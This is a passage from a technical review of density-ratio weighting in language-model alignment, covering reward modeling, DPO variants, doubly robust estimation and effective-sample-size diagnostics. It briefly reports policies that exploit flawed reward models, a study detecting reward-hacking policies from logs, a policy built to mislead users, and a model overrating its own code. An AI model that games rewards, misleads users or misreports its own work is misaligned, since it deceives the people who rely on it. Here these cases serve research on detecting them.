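| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.4 | 10.9 | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6 | 64.5 | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

The 6.9B runs used GRPO, a relative of PPO. WPO is a weighted form of DPO, discussed below. Only the first row averages three runs, with standard deviations of 1.7 to 2.9 points for PPO and the corrected method. The procedure as a whole clearly works. When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano did the labelling and judging, the win rate rose from 57.0% with PPO to 70.4% with three stages.

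### Weights between 0.90 and 1.00

It is much less clear that the weights are the reason. In all the main language-model runs, Ackermann and colleagues replaced each ratio with a relative density ratio that cannot exceed 10, then raised the result to the power 0.001, so the largest possible weight is $10^{0.001}$, or about 1.002. A pair that is $e^{100}$ times less probable under the new policy than under the old one still gets a weight of about 0.90. They also tried omitting the relative ratio, in which case a pair that is $e^{100}$ times more probable under the new policy gets a weight of about 1.1. In the tempering terms used earlier, this exponent moves the effective target a thousandth of the way from the source to the intended target.

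The paper tempers the weights for the usual reason, that raw weights vary too much with limited data. The appendix suggests that an exponent of 0.001 roughly gives the geometric mean of the token ratios, since its chat responses have 106 tokens. But the geometric mean would need an exponent of 1/106, or about 0.009, for one response and half that for a pair.

The appendix also tests other exponents, with one run each and two stages.

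| Exponent | Weight for a log ratio of +100 nats | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.1 | 74.3% |
| 0.003 | 1.3 | 70.0% |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 74.3% |
| 0.03 | 20 | 72.2% |
| PPO, no retraining | – | 64.4% |

Changing the exponent thirtyfold has no consistent effect. If the weights caused the ten-point gain over PPO, weights of 1.1 and 20 would probably produce rather different results.

An ablation points to another cause. The corrected method also changes the RLHF penalty, which now applies to drift from wherever the policy stood at the last retraining. This lets the policy travel further from the starting model. In a single run, PPO scored 59.6%. Resetting the optimizer and the network that predicts future rewards gave 60.0%. Changing the penalty's reference point, while keeping the first reward model, gave 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three, so about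 two thirds of the final gain came without any reweighting. (The paper notes that a concurrent project, ProRL, uses the same change of reference by itself.)

The remaining one to four points come from retraining the reward model, but no run retrains it with equal weights. Retraining might help even with equal weights, because the policy has learned to exploit the first model's mistakes by the end of the first stage, and a second model would probably make slightly different ones. Going by the paper's timings, that control would have taken about three and a half hours on eight GPUs for the two-stage version.

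The only experiment with untempered weights uses a two-dimensional action instead of text. The reward surface has many peaks, and the reward model has only four hidden units, so it can fit the surface well in only one area at a time. PPO's true reward rises and then falls, while the corrected version gets close to the best policy in three stages. Shimodaira's theory describes this situation, where the model is badly misspecified and the weights are manageable. The experiment shows that the idea can work but does not establish that it works at the scale of text.

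### Weighting DPO by the policy's own probability

In 2024, Wenxuan Zhou and colleagues proposed weighted preference optimization (WPO), which multiplies the DPO loss by $\pi(y_w \mid x)\,\pi(y_l \mid x)$, the current policy's probability of generating both responses. Ackermann and colleagues point out that this weight is the numerator of the density ratio without its denominator. The weight is the right correction only if the source generated every response equally often.

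Suppose 80% of the labelled responses are formal and 20% casual, and the current policy writes both equally often. For single responses, the correct weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for formal and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for casual. WPO gives both kinds a weight of 0.5, so the weighted data are still 80% formal. In general, WPO's effective target is proportional to the product of the source and policy densities, so it favors responses that are common under both.

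The raw probability also depends heavily on response length. If each token has a probability of 0.5, a 50-token response gets about $10^{15}$ times the weight of a 100-token one. The version in the comparison therefore normalizes for length.

The comparison of WPO with DPO isolates the effect of the weights, unlike the tests of off-policy correction, because the two runs otherwise share an implementation. In the paper's table of results, WPO outperforms DPO in three of the six settings and does worse in the other three, although the paper describes it as a consistent improvement. No difference is larger than 3.3 points.

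### Correcting biased AI labels

Debiased DPO, the first of the two methods from Xia and colleagues, puts the weights in a correction term. Call the DPO loss $\ell_H$ with the human label and $\ell_{AI}$ with the AI judge's label. The developer wants the average of $\ell_H$ over a large pool that has only AI labels. Adding and subtracting $\ell_{AI}$, then applying the importance-weighting identity, gives

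$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{pool}}[\ell_H] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{pool}}[\ell_{AI}] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{small}}\big[w\,(\ell_{AI}-\ell_H)\big]$$

where "small" is the set with both kinds of label. Replacing the two expectations with sample averages gives the corrected loss shown at the start.

The correction has a simple form that makes its risks easier to see. If the judge and the human disagree, let $h$ be the policy's implied reward for the human's choice minus its implied reward for the other response. Then $\ell_{AI}-\ell_H = \log\sigma(h)-\log\sigma(-h) = h$, so

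$$\hat L = \hat L_{AI} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{disagreements}} w_i\,h_i$$

An ordinary DPO pair stops affecting training once the policy ranks it correctly by a wide margin. In this loss, a disagreement pair keeps contributing a gradient proportional to $w_i$, no matter how large $h_i$ gets. A flexible enough policy could therefore lower the loss forever by memorizing the human's choices on those pairs. The theory rules this out by assuming bounded rewards, and short training probably prevents it in practice, but the persistent gradient still makes a large weight on a disagreement pair riskier than the same weight in an ordinary loss.

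The paper's overlap assumption for this method requires the density ratios to stay above some $\epsilon > 0$, when it should limit how large they can get. If the ratio is 0.5 on 9,999 of 10,000 examples and about 5,000 on the remaining one, the assumption holds with $\epsilon = 0.5$, but the usable fraction of the data is 0.04%. The assumption also excludes ratios of zero, which do no harm beyond wasting labels.

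It also requires the reference policy to give every response a probability of at least $\epsilon$. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{940}$ possible responses of 200 tokens, so $\epsilon$ could be no larger than $10^{-940}$. The error bound is proportional to $1/\epsilon$.

In most experiments, Xia and colleagues took trusted labels, flipped 40% of them at random to imitate a poor AI judge, and restored the true labels on a random 20% of the pairs. For the last row of the table below, a weak language model labelled the pairs instead, and its labels matched a stronger model's 62% of the time. The figures are win rates in percent, against the starting model for movie reviews and against reference answers for the other tasks.

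| Task | DPO on the mixed labels | Debiased DPO | DPO with every label trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive movie reviews | 83.9 | 93.3 | 96.1 |
| Summaries | 65.0 | 78.8 | 80.4 |
| Dialogue | 55.3 | 67.1 | 68.0 |
| Dialogue, weak AI judge | 72.3 | 79.1 | 83.7 |

These large gains show that subtracting the estimated label error works, but they don't test the density ratio. The pairs with trusted labels are a random subset of the same pool, so the true ratio is 1 for every pair. There is no shift in responses to correct for, so the experiment couldn't detect a failure to correct one. The table also lacks a run of DPO on the trusted 20% alone, which would show how much the AI labels added.

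The second method, debiased identity preference optimization, maximizes a corrected win rate, and its density ratios do change during training. The win rate on summaries rose from 66.2% to 71.7%, compared with 85.3% when every label was trusted. An existing offline method with no density ratios reached 73.1% on the same task. The dialogue experiment limited completions to 32 tokens, which keeps the ratios far smaller than they would be for answers of ordinary length.

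The theory assumes that all ratios lie within the clipping range, where clipping has no effect. The experiments include no baseline with the ratios set to 1 and don't compare different clipping ranges, so we can't tell how much the weights contributed.

### Two chances to be right about a win rate

A more complete use of an outcome model comes from Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*. They estimate how often responses from a policy $\pi$ would beat those from the reference policy that wrote the labelled pairs:

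$$\hat p(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\hat m_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(w_{i1}-w_{i2})\,(Z_i-\hat g_i)\Big], \qquad w_{ia} = \frac{\pi(y_{ia}\mid x_i)}{\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{ia}\mid x_i)}$$

Here $\hat m_i$ is a preference model's predicted win rate for fresh responses from $\pi$ against the two logged ones. $Z_i$ is 1 if the rater preferred the first response and 0 otherwise, and $\hat g_i$ is the model's predicted probability that the rater prefers the first. Suppose $\pi$ makes the first response three times as likely as before and the second half as likely, and the model gives the first a 60% chance of winning. The correction is ½ × 2.5 × 0.4 = 0.5 if the rater prefers the first response and −0.75 if the rater prefers the second.

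The difference of weights arises because the estimator uses every pair twice, once in each order. Each weight covers only one response, because the opponent comes from the reference policy, which is already the source and needs no correction. With 200-token responses from closely matched models, weighting one response instead of both raises the usable fraction from 2% to 14%.

This doubly robust estimate needs only one of the preference model and the estimated reference policy to be correct. When Xu and colleagues train a policy to maximize it, the policy's shortfall contains the product

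$$\big\lVert \hat\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_{\text{ref}} - 1 \big\rVert \cdot \lVert \hat g - g \rVert$$

whereas their bound for PPO contains the reward model's error alone and their bound for DPO contains the reference policy's error alone. The product helps when both errors are small, but for whole responses the first factor is hard to keep small. If the estimated reference policy is off by about 10% at each token, independently, the ratio's error over 200 tokens has a root mean square of about 2.5. The product is then larger than the preference model's error by itself. These are upper limits with unknown constants, so the real error could be much smaller, but the formula no longer promises an improvement.

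The overlap assumption puts an upper limit on $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is the right side to bound. The implementation enforces this limit during training by clipping the ratio to between 0.04 and 2.5. With 200-token responses and the usual 10% difference per token, slightly more than half of the responses sampled from the policy have weights above 2.5. The weighted term then corrects only partially, and the guarantee no longer holds if the preference model is wrong.

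One of the experiments does test the weights, by estimating a policy's win rate on movie reviews that begin with five given words. Xu and colleagues used random numbers between 0 and 1 as the wrong preference model and a model without fine-tuning as the wrong reference policy. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the root-mean-square errors, in percentage points, were as follows.

| Preference model | Reference policy | Error, 1,000 pairs | Error, 3,000 pairs |
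|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| Right | Wrong | 14.6 | 9.2 |
| Wrong | Right | 13.7 | 12.9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 26.3 | 21.4 |

Correct weights cut the error from 21.4 to 12.9 points even when the preference model was pure noise. But tripling the sample should cut random error by about 40%, and the error in the third row barely fell. The likely cause is bias from clipping, since this experiment capped the ratios at 100 whenever the reference policy was right. An error of 13 points is also too large for most policy comparisons.

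The training experiments are harder to interpret because the method also draws fresh responses during training and maximizes a win rate instead of a reward, and no run drops only the weighted term. On summaries, the method beat seven variants of DPO, with win rates from 57.5% to 98.5%. In dialogue, it beat PPO 57% of the time with the same preference model. The paper acknowledges that even with clipping, the weights can have high variance when the policies differ substantially.

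### A ratio between good and bad responses

Preference optimization also uses density ratios when there is no target distribution to correct toward. In 2025, Rei Higuchi and Taiji Suzuki introduced direct density ratio optimization, which starts from a set of preferred responses with density $p^+$ and a set of rejected ones with density $p^-$. It trains the policy to match $p^+$ by fitting the ratio $p^-/p^+$. This avoids the Bradley-Terry model, but the ratio is infinite wherever rejected responses occur and preferred ones never do. For example, if one rejected response in 100 contains an insult and no preferred response does, the ratio is infinite for the responses with insults, and the method's gradients spike. Higuchi and Suzuki stabilized the gradients with an extra transformation of the loss, but with this change the method is no longer guaranteed to converge to $p^+$.

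The remedy in Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, is to assume that the reference policy is a mixture of the two densities and fit

$$\frac{p^+}{p_{\text{ref}}} = \frac{p^+}{\alpha\,p^+ + (1-\alpha)\,p^-} \le \frac{1}{\alpha}$$

In the main dataset, where 39% of responses were preferred, the ratio cannot exceed 2.6. The loss multiplies the gradient of each preferred response by a number between $-1$ and $\alpha$, and that of each rejected response by a number between 0 and $1-\alpha$, so no single response can dominate an update. Clipping the total gradient would not ensure this, because one response could already have determined the gradient's direction.

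On that dataset, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters won 17.3% of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo, up from 15.7% with the older method. On a second dataset, the two methods were about equal. These experiments show that a bounded ratio can replace the extra transformation, but they don't move data from one distribution to another. The mixture assumption also cannot be exactly true in all of the experiments, because Takahashi and colleagues used the same fixed responses with four reference models, and one mixture cannot equal four different distributions.

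### Which experiments isolate the weights

| Method | What the ratio multiplies | Overlap assumption | Does an experiment isolate the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy corrected reward modeling | Reward-model loss | Source covers policy; weights at most $W$ | Not with text |
| WPO | DPO loss | Source is uniform, for an exact correction | Yes, against DPO; mixed results |
| Debiased DPO | Difference between losses under AI and human labels | Ratios above $\epsilon$ | No; the true ratio is 1 |
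| Debiased identity preference optimization | Difference between AI and human labels | Ratios between $\epsilon$ and $1/\epsilon$ | No |
| Doubly robust preference optimization | Preference model's errors | Ratios have an upper limit | Yes for evaluation, no for training |
| Relative density ratio optimization | Nothing; the loss fits the ratio itself | Reference policy is a mixture of good and bad responses | Not applicable |

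Sana and colleagues found a small gain over unweighted DPO by weighting raters instead of texts. This remains the clearest positive result for known weights.

### Do weights fade in large networks?

Even correct weights might not change a large network much. In 2019, Jonathon Byrd and Zachary Lipton reported that importance weights affected deep classifiers early in training but had less effect as training continued. Penalizing large parameters or using batch normalization restored some of the effect.

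The logistic loss explains much of this. Suppose a reward model ranks a pair correctly by a margin $m$. When $m$ is large, the pair's weighted gradient is proportional to

$$w\,\sigma(-m) \approx e^{-(m-\log w)}$$

A weight of 50 therefore has the same effect as requiring an extra margin of $\log 50 \approx 3.9$. That is a large addition early in training, when margins are near zero, but it hardly matters if the network can rank every training pair correctly and training continues until the margins are around 40. Almost every text pair is unique, so a large enough network can memorize even inconsistent labels and reach this state.

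Ke Alexander Wang and colleagues argued in 2021 that the loss, rather than the size of the network, makes the weights lose their effect, since the weights stayed effective under losses whose tails shrink more slowly. The reward-model and DPO losses are both logistic, so they are exposed to this problem. It should matter less when training is short, because the margins don't have time to grow.

The weights in off-policy corrected reward modeling were nearly equal, so its results can't settle the question. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* provides better evidence. It reports that weights still lowered the test loss of a 7-billion-parameter reward model after a single pass through the data, although those weights are not density ratios.

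### Learning the weights from target labels

*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* drops the density ratio and asks directly which weights give the best reward model on the target. It needs a small set of labelled target pairs. Every training pair starts with a weight of 1. The researchers train a reward model, measure its loss $L'$ on the target pairs, and compute how $L'$ would change if each training pair had counted slightly more. This derivative runs through the whole training process, or through a long segment of it. They then update

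$$w_i \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; w_i - \eta\,\frac{\partial L'}{\partial w_i}\right)$$

with a step size $\eta$, and repeat. Using much shorter segments was cheaper but considerably worse.

Unweighted training on 155,577 comparisons from the public website Arena gave a test loss of 0.663 when the target was science, mathematics and coding questions, barely better than the 0.693 from guessing. Learned weights reduced the loss to 0.557. This is a fair test of whether weighting helps, because the unweighted runs used matching random seeds and the test pairs played no part in choosing the weights.

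Density ratios might not have done as well, because learned weights can also correct for differences in labels. In one experiment, 45,000 pairs had human labels and 110,000 had labels from Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Both sets were random samples from the same pool, so a density ratio over the texts would be 1 for every pair. Adding the Gemini labels gave no improvement over human labels alone when the pairs were unweighted, but the combination gave the best result with learned weights, presumably because the procedure gave more weight to pairs whose labels agreed with the target's.

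This advantage requires labels from the target distribution, and a developer who has them could train on them instead. The researchers compared the two uses on target sets of several sizes, up to 6,796 pairs. At every size, test loss was lowest when they kept 250 pairs to learn the weights and added the rest to the training data.

Learning the weights takes several training runs, but these can use a small model. Weights learned with a half-billion-parameter model also helped models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. A second version computes each weight as a simple function of a numerical summary of the pair's text. This function has only 4,609 parameters and can assign weights to new data, and the second version performed about as well as the first in most tests. The method makes no formal overlap assumption, but it can only emphasize examples already in the labelled dataset.

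### Matching representations instead of weighting

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) handles a target that the source doesn't cover at all by changing the reward model's internal representations. The method trains on labelled source pairs and unlabelled target texts. One part of the network, the critic, learns to tell source from target using these representations, while the language model learns to make source and target representations indistinguishable. A third part learns the source preferences as usual.

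The critic estimates the Wasserstein distance, the cost of moving one distribution's probability until it matches the other. Unlike a density ratio, this is meaningful even for distributions with no overlap. Wu and Choudhury prove that

$$\text{target error} \le \text{source error} + \frac{K}{2}\,W_1$$

where $W_1$ is the distance and $K$ limits how fast the reward can change between nearby texts. The theorem measures distance between the texts, while training reduces distance between their representations. This difference matters because the critic sees no target labels. It could match good English answers with bad Korean ones and still report a distance of zero.

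The matching usually helped. When the source was English and the targets were Korean, Thai and Chinese, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 66.1%. Reweighting English text could not have represented those targets. On legal questions in Korean, accuracy rose from 60% to 68%, close to the 69% achieved by training on Korean labels. When the source was cleaned-up text and the target was ordinary internet posts, average accuracy rose from 67.1% to 70.3%.

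A further gain, from 84.5% to 92.0%, did not come from correcting for shift, because the ten labelled examples and the unlabelled target came from the same distribution. In the hardest test, which moved from short argument fragments to whole student essays, the correlation with human scores rose from 0.52 to 0.58. Two simpler methods reached 0.57, and a model trained on labelled essays reached 0.86.

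## Which diagnostics have given warning in language-model experiments?

Most of the reweighting experiments described so far report win rates or test losses but do not describe the weights. A few studies also recorded diagnostics, so we can check whether the diagnostics would have revealed a problem.

The most detailed of these studies, *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025), evaluates models instead of training them. It took 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare language models, and collected a response to each from five policies. The logging policy, whose responses serve as the source data, was the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. The others were the same model with a different random seed, the same model with an elaborate system prompt, the larger 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and a model instructed to confuse and mislead the user. OpenAI's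 GPT-5 scored every response, and the study treats these scores, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, as the truth. GPT-4.1 nano, which is about 16 times cheaper, also scored every response.

The aim was to rank the policies using GPT-5's scores for only some responses. One approach reweights the logging policy's responses toward each of the other policies. Another generates fresh responses from each policy, scores them with the cheap judge, and converts those scores into estimates of GPT-5's scores.

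| Method | Policy pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| Logged responses, raw weights | 38% |
| Logged responses, stabilized weights | 47% |
| Fresh responses, unconverted judge scores | 91% |
| Fresh responses, converted judge scores | 94% |
| Fresh responses plus a weighted correction (doubly robust) | 94% |

Random guessing would score 50%. Most of the advantage comes from having fresh responses, since even the unconverted scores reached 91%. Adding a weighted correction to the fresh responses did not improve the result.

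### A healthy ESS and a useless ranking

Stabilization raised the effective sample size (ESS) from below 1% to above 80% for every policy except the copy, which started higher. The procedure fits the weights with functions that can only rise, or only fall, as the judge's score increases. It then mixes these fits, optionally with a constant weight of 1, in the proportions that minimize the estimated variance. By default, it then shrinks the result toward 1 until the variance is at most 1. That last step alone guarantees an ESS of at least 50%, because the ESS as a fraction of the sample size is $1/(1+\mathrm{Var}(w))$. The stabilized weights would therefore pass the paper's suggested minimum of 30% whatever the data.

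Landesberg and Narayan conclude that a high ESS is not enough if the logging policy rarely generates the responses that the target policy does. A simpler explanation for the 47% is that nearly equal weights hardly correct anything. If the weights average 1, the weighted and unweighted average scores differ by at most the standard deviation of the weights times that of the scores. The misleading policy's stabilized ESS of 84.6% means that its weights have a standard deviation of 0.43. Scores between 0 and 1 that average about 0.75, as the ordinary policies' scores did, also have a standard deviation of at most 0.43. The weighted estimate therefore can't fall below about 0.57, but the policy's true score was below 0.5.

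The size of the errors fits this explanation. With the misleading policy excluded, stabilized weighting had a typical error of about 0.025, roughly the same as the error from scoring fresh responses. The ordinary policies have similar true scores, so an estimate that stays near the logging policy's average is accurate for all of them but can't rank them.

The raw weights gave clear warning. Their ESS was below 1% for all three policies that really differed from the logging policy, and their tail estimates correspond to $k$ between 1.8 and 7.7, far above the 0.7 limit for Pareto k-hat. This illustrates why diagnostics should be computed on the raw weights. The confidence intervals also gave warning. Nominal 95% intervals from stabilized weighting contained the truth 99% of the time, but they were so wide that their interval score, which penalizes both width and misses, was about ten times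 worse than with fresh responses. Reporting intervals, as Dutta and colleagues advise, would have shown that the weighted estimates could not distinguish the policies.

### A model compared with its own copy

The copy of the logging policy should have had a weight of exactly 1 on every response, and so an effective sample size (ESS) of 100%, but its raw ESS was 26%. Landesberg and Narayan calculated the weights from token probabilities, which they got by feeding finished responses back to each model through a commercial service. Those probabilities were not reproducible, which they attribute to rounding and other variation within the service.

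If the errors in the log weight are roughly normal, an ESS of 26% implies a standard deviation of about 1.2, so the computed weight for an identical model is typically off by a factor of three. The other policies' weights contain this noise as well. According to the paper, its experiments can't separate the effect of unreliable probabilities from that of poor overlap. Comparing a model with itself requires no labels, and a developer who skips this check may mistake a software fault for a problem with the data.

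### Target-typicality coverage

The paper proposes a measure of overlap that does not depend on the weights. For a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, compute the average surprisal per token under the target policy,

$$\bar\ell(x,y) = -\frac{1}{|y|}\log \pi_T(y \mid x)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. Do this for responses that the target policy wrote, and find the value $q$ that 90% of them do not exceed. The target-typical region is every response with $\bar\ell \le q$. Target-typicality coverage, $\beta$, is the share of the logging policy's responses that fall in this region. If the two policies were identical, it would be 0.9.

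The measure comes with a bound on precision. For $n$ logged responses with correct density ratios as weights,

$$\mathrm{SE} \;\ge\; \sigma\,\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\beta n}}\,\sqrt{1+\chi^2_{\text{region}}}$$

Here $\alpha = 0.9$ is the target's probability of the region, $\sigma$ is the smallest standard deviation of the score for any fixed response in the region, and $\chi^2_{\text{region}}$ measures how much the two policies differ within the region. The proof keeps only the variance from score noise inside the region. The region contributes exactly $(\alpha^2/\beta)(1+\chi^2_{\text{region}})$ to the average of $w^2$ under the source.

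The coverage factor $\alpha/\sqrt\beta$ is 0.9/√0.70 = 1.08 at the paper's recommended minimum coverage of 0.70, and 0.9/√0.19 = 2.06 at 0.19, the lowest coverage in the study. The drop in coverage from 0.70 to 0.19 less than doubles the bound.

| Target policy | Raw ESS | Stabilized ESS | Coverage | Coverage factor | Total factor in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 26.2% | 99.0% | 0.80 | 1.01 | 1.9 |
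| Elaborate prompt | 0.6% | 95.4% | 0.49 | 1.28 | 60.5 |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82.1% | 0.19 | 2.06 | 23.8 |
| Misleading | 0.4% | 84.6% | 0.26 | 1.78 | 37.6 |

Most of the total must therefore come from differences within the region, which coverage does not measure. Of the last three policies, the one with the elaborate prompt had the best coverage but the worst total. The totals are also unreliable. With correct weights, the total can't exceed one divided by the square root of the usable fraction. For an ESS of 0.6%, that limit is about 13, but the reported total is 60. Both the total and the ESS depend on the same few very large weights.

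### Where the 0.70 comes from

Landesberg and Narayan say they set the threshold for detecting differences of about 0.02 with about 5,000 responses. They don't show a calculation, but one can be reconstructed from the bound. Detecting a difference of 0.02 between two independent estimates with 80% power requires a standard error of about 0.005 for each. If the two policies have the same distribution within the region, a coverage of 0.70 just allows this when $\sigma$ is 0.33, and a coverage of 0.19 would be enough if $\sigma$ were 0.17.

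$\sigma$ measures how much GPT-5's score would vary if it scored the same response again. Nobody knows its right value because the study scored each response only once. If a scorer always gave the same response the same score, $\sigma$ would be zero and the bound would be uninformative. The estimates would still be noisy because the weights vary across responses, but the proof discards this part of the variance. The bound also assumes true density ratios, so it does not apply to stabilized weights, which reduce variance but introduce bias.

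A fixed threshold also ignores the size of the dataset. A coverage of 0.02 with 100,000 logged responses gives a bound only a third higher than a coverage of 0.70 with 5,000. The experiment also provides little support for 0.70 specifically, because it tested only four target policies and any threshold between 0.50 and 0.79 would have sorted them the same way. It is more reasonable to treat 0.70 as a rule of thumb for datasets of about 5,000 responses than as a property of language models.

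### Can atypical text have low surprisal?

Coverage can be high even when reweighting would need a very large sample, and this is a more serious problem than the threshold. The "typical" region has an upper limit on surprisal but no lower one. Suppose each example is 100 coin flips, and the coin lands heads 90% of the time under the target and 99% under the source. The target usually produces about ten tails and the source about one. Sequences with fewer tails are individually more probable under the target, so almost every source sequence falls in the typical region and coverage is about 100%. But the KL divergence is 14.4 nats, and by Chatterjee and Diaconis's estimate, reweighting would need about 1.9 million sequences.

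The equivalent in text is a source that writes safe, repetitive or formulaic answers. A model sampled at a very low temperature would get an excellent coverage score against the same model at an ordinary temperature, despite missing most of the variety in that model's responses. Averaging over tokens also hides very unlikely ones, since a token with a probability of one in a billion adds only 0.04 nats to the per-token average of a 500-token response. Because $q$ is the same for all prompts, an odd answer to a predictable question can also pass.

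The paper argues that coverage must shrink exponentially with length whenever the policies differ at each token, but the coins are a counterexample. Coverage did behave as predicted in the paper's own simulation, where the target favored tokens with higher rewards. For medium and large differences between the policies, coverage fell from above 0.8 at 25 tokens to below 0.01 at 400, while the error of weighting with exact ratios grew from about 0.02 to 0.5. The measure is therefore good at detecting a source whose text surprises the target model, but it can miss one whose text is too predictable. A lower limit on surprisal would catch the coins, but not a source that always wrote the same typical response.

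A more direct check is to take the target's responses and measure how often the source would have written them. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, an exploratory study with one random seed, does something like this. A half-billion-parameter model plays Wordle by choosing among 156 words, so the density ratios are exact. For a harmlessly altered policy, the weighted estimate was 0.397, and running the policy gave between 0.385 and 0.401. The ESS as a share of the data was 0.00 for every policy built to exploit a flawed score, but it was also only 0.03 for the best honest improvement. A low ESS therefore showed that a policy had moved away from the logs, but not whether it had become better or worse. The study also measured the share of each new policy's guesses that the logging policy would have made only through its minimum level of random exploration. That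 share was at most 5% for harmless policies, 12% for a plainly bad one and 15–16% for the exploiters. The post presents this as a pattern worth testing, not as a detector.

### Checking a few labels from the target

None of these measures can show that the scores themselves have changed meaning. Landesberg and Narayan have a check for this, which they call a mean transport test. They learn a function $f$ that converts the cheap judge's score, together with the response's length, into an estimate of GPT-5's score, using responses from the logging policy. For each target policy, GPT-5 then scores a sample of fresh responses, and a t-test checks whether the average residual is zero. The residual matters because

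$$\mathbb{E}_T[g] - \mathbb{E}_T[f] = \mathbb{E}_T[g - f]$$

where $g$ is GPT-5's score. The average residual is exactly the error in the policy's estimated score. The paper recommends between 50 and 200 labels per policy, and if the test fails, either refitting $f$ on that policy or declining to report a score for it.

Three policies passed the audit. The misleading one failed with an average residual of −0.31, meaning its converted scores were far too high. The paper gives 0.48 as that policy's corrected score, but this must be the estimate before correction, because otherwise the uncorrected estimate would have been 0.79. That would have ranked the worst policy first and made an accuracy of 94% impossible. The true score was therefore around 0.17. In a second experiment, on programming problems where unit tests provided the ground truth, the audit detected a deliberately buggy policy (−0.28)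 and found that GPT-4o mini overrated its own code by 6.5 percentage points.

An error of 0.31 is easy to detect. If the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.2, 100 labels are enough to detect an error of 0.07 about 80% of the time, after the paper's adjustment for testing four policies. Detecting an error of 0.02, the paper's target for detecting differences between policies, would take about 1,100 labels. The average residual can also be zero because errors in different groups cancel, so the paper suggests checking the residuals separately at different levels of the predicted score.

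The same idea works for weighted preference data. In the earlier version of the toy dataset where target users liked the longer medical answer more than the source raters did, the weighted estimate was 49% and the true rate was 64%. A hundred labelled target pairs would give an estimate of around 64% with a standard error of 5 points, which is three standard errors above the weighted estimate.

### Stale responses in reinforcement learning

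ESS has a better record in reinforcement learning, where the source and target are usually two versions of one model. Many developers avoid idle hardware by generating responses with a copy of the policy that is several updates old while the policy itself keeps training. Importance weights correct for the difference between the two versions, and the software can compute the weights' ESS at every step.

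Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, using responses generated up to ten updates earlier. The effective sample size (ESS) fell first. Then the KL divergence between the version that generated the responses and the version being trained jumped, and reward and accuracy dropped sharply. The same sequence occurred when they trained a smaller model on school mathematics. Capping each response's weight at 8 delayed the collapse longer than the other caps and filters they tried, but did not reliably prevent it.

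Instead of setting a minimum ESS, they multiply the learning rate by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{ESS share now}}{\text{ESS share with fresh responses}}}$$

so a fall from 1 to 0.25 halves the size of each update. They compute the ESS from the uncapped weights, even though training uses capped ones. The denominator turned out to matter. It was 1.0 for the mathematics task but 0.55 for a task where the model used tools and wrote up to 12,288 tokens. On that task, a minimum of 60% would have sounded the alarm when nothing was stale. Together with a second change that reduces the variance of the gradient, this rule kept training stable with responses up to 128 updates old. On the tool-use task, it matched ordinary training in 169 GPU-hours instead of 420.

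ESS did not measure how well the model was learning, though. A run with a tenth of the learning rate had similar ESS levels but learned more slowly and ended up less accurate.

Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, give a threshold for the ESS. They trained small Qwen3 models on arithmetic puzzles for 40 steps, using only responses from the initial model. They measured damage as the distance between each trained model and one trained on fresh responses, relative to the distance between two independent runs on fresh responses. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, importance weighting kept the model within that normal distance until step 11, when the ESS also fell below one half. A calculation that assumed normally distributed log ratios predicted this drop in ESS three steps too late because the actual weights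 had a heavier tail.

Their remedy is to copy the current policy into the program that generates responses whenever the ESS falls below one half, which amounts to collecting new source data. This prevented collapses that clipping alone did not prevent and that a KL divergence measured on the old model's text did not detect. That divergence depends only on text that the source produced, so it can miss problems outside that text, as in the missed-region example.

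The threshold of one half does not apply to whole responses, because Li and colleagues use a separate ratio for each token. If the usable fraction were one half at every token and the tokens were independent, it would be about one in a million for a 20-token response. Staying close to the fresh-data model also did not guarantee quality. With 0.6 billion parameters, their full method stayed within twice the normal distance but solved 31.7% of test puzzles, compared with 46.5% for training on fresh responses.

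### When the ESS becomes a setting

Mohajer Hamidi, Behdin and colleagues (2026), in *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)*, raise the weights of each prompt's responses to the largest power, up to 1, that keeps the ESS above a target share. With the five weights used earlier (0.2, 0.5, 1, 2 and 50) and a target of one half, the power would be about 0.43.

With responses 32 updates old, this method averaged 44.4% across five mathematics benchmarks on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, against 42.3% for the best rival. Plain GRPO, which resembles the method with the power fixed at zero, averaged 34.2%. The comparison changes more than the weights, so it doesn't isolate their effect, but it is more encouraging than the experiments on off-policy reward modeling, where changing the power made no consistent difference. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the method averaged 18.5%, against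 16.2% for the best rival.

Since the software enforces the ESS, the power is the useful number to watch. The weights make nearly the full correction if the power is close to 1 for most prompts, and almost none if it is close to 0. Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not worked out the bias from choosing the power on the same data.

### Why the ESS worked for stale responses

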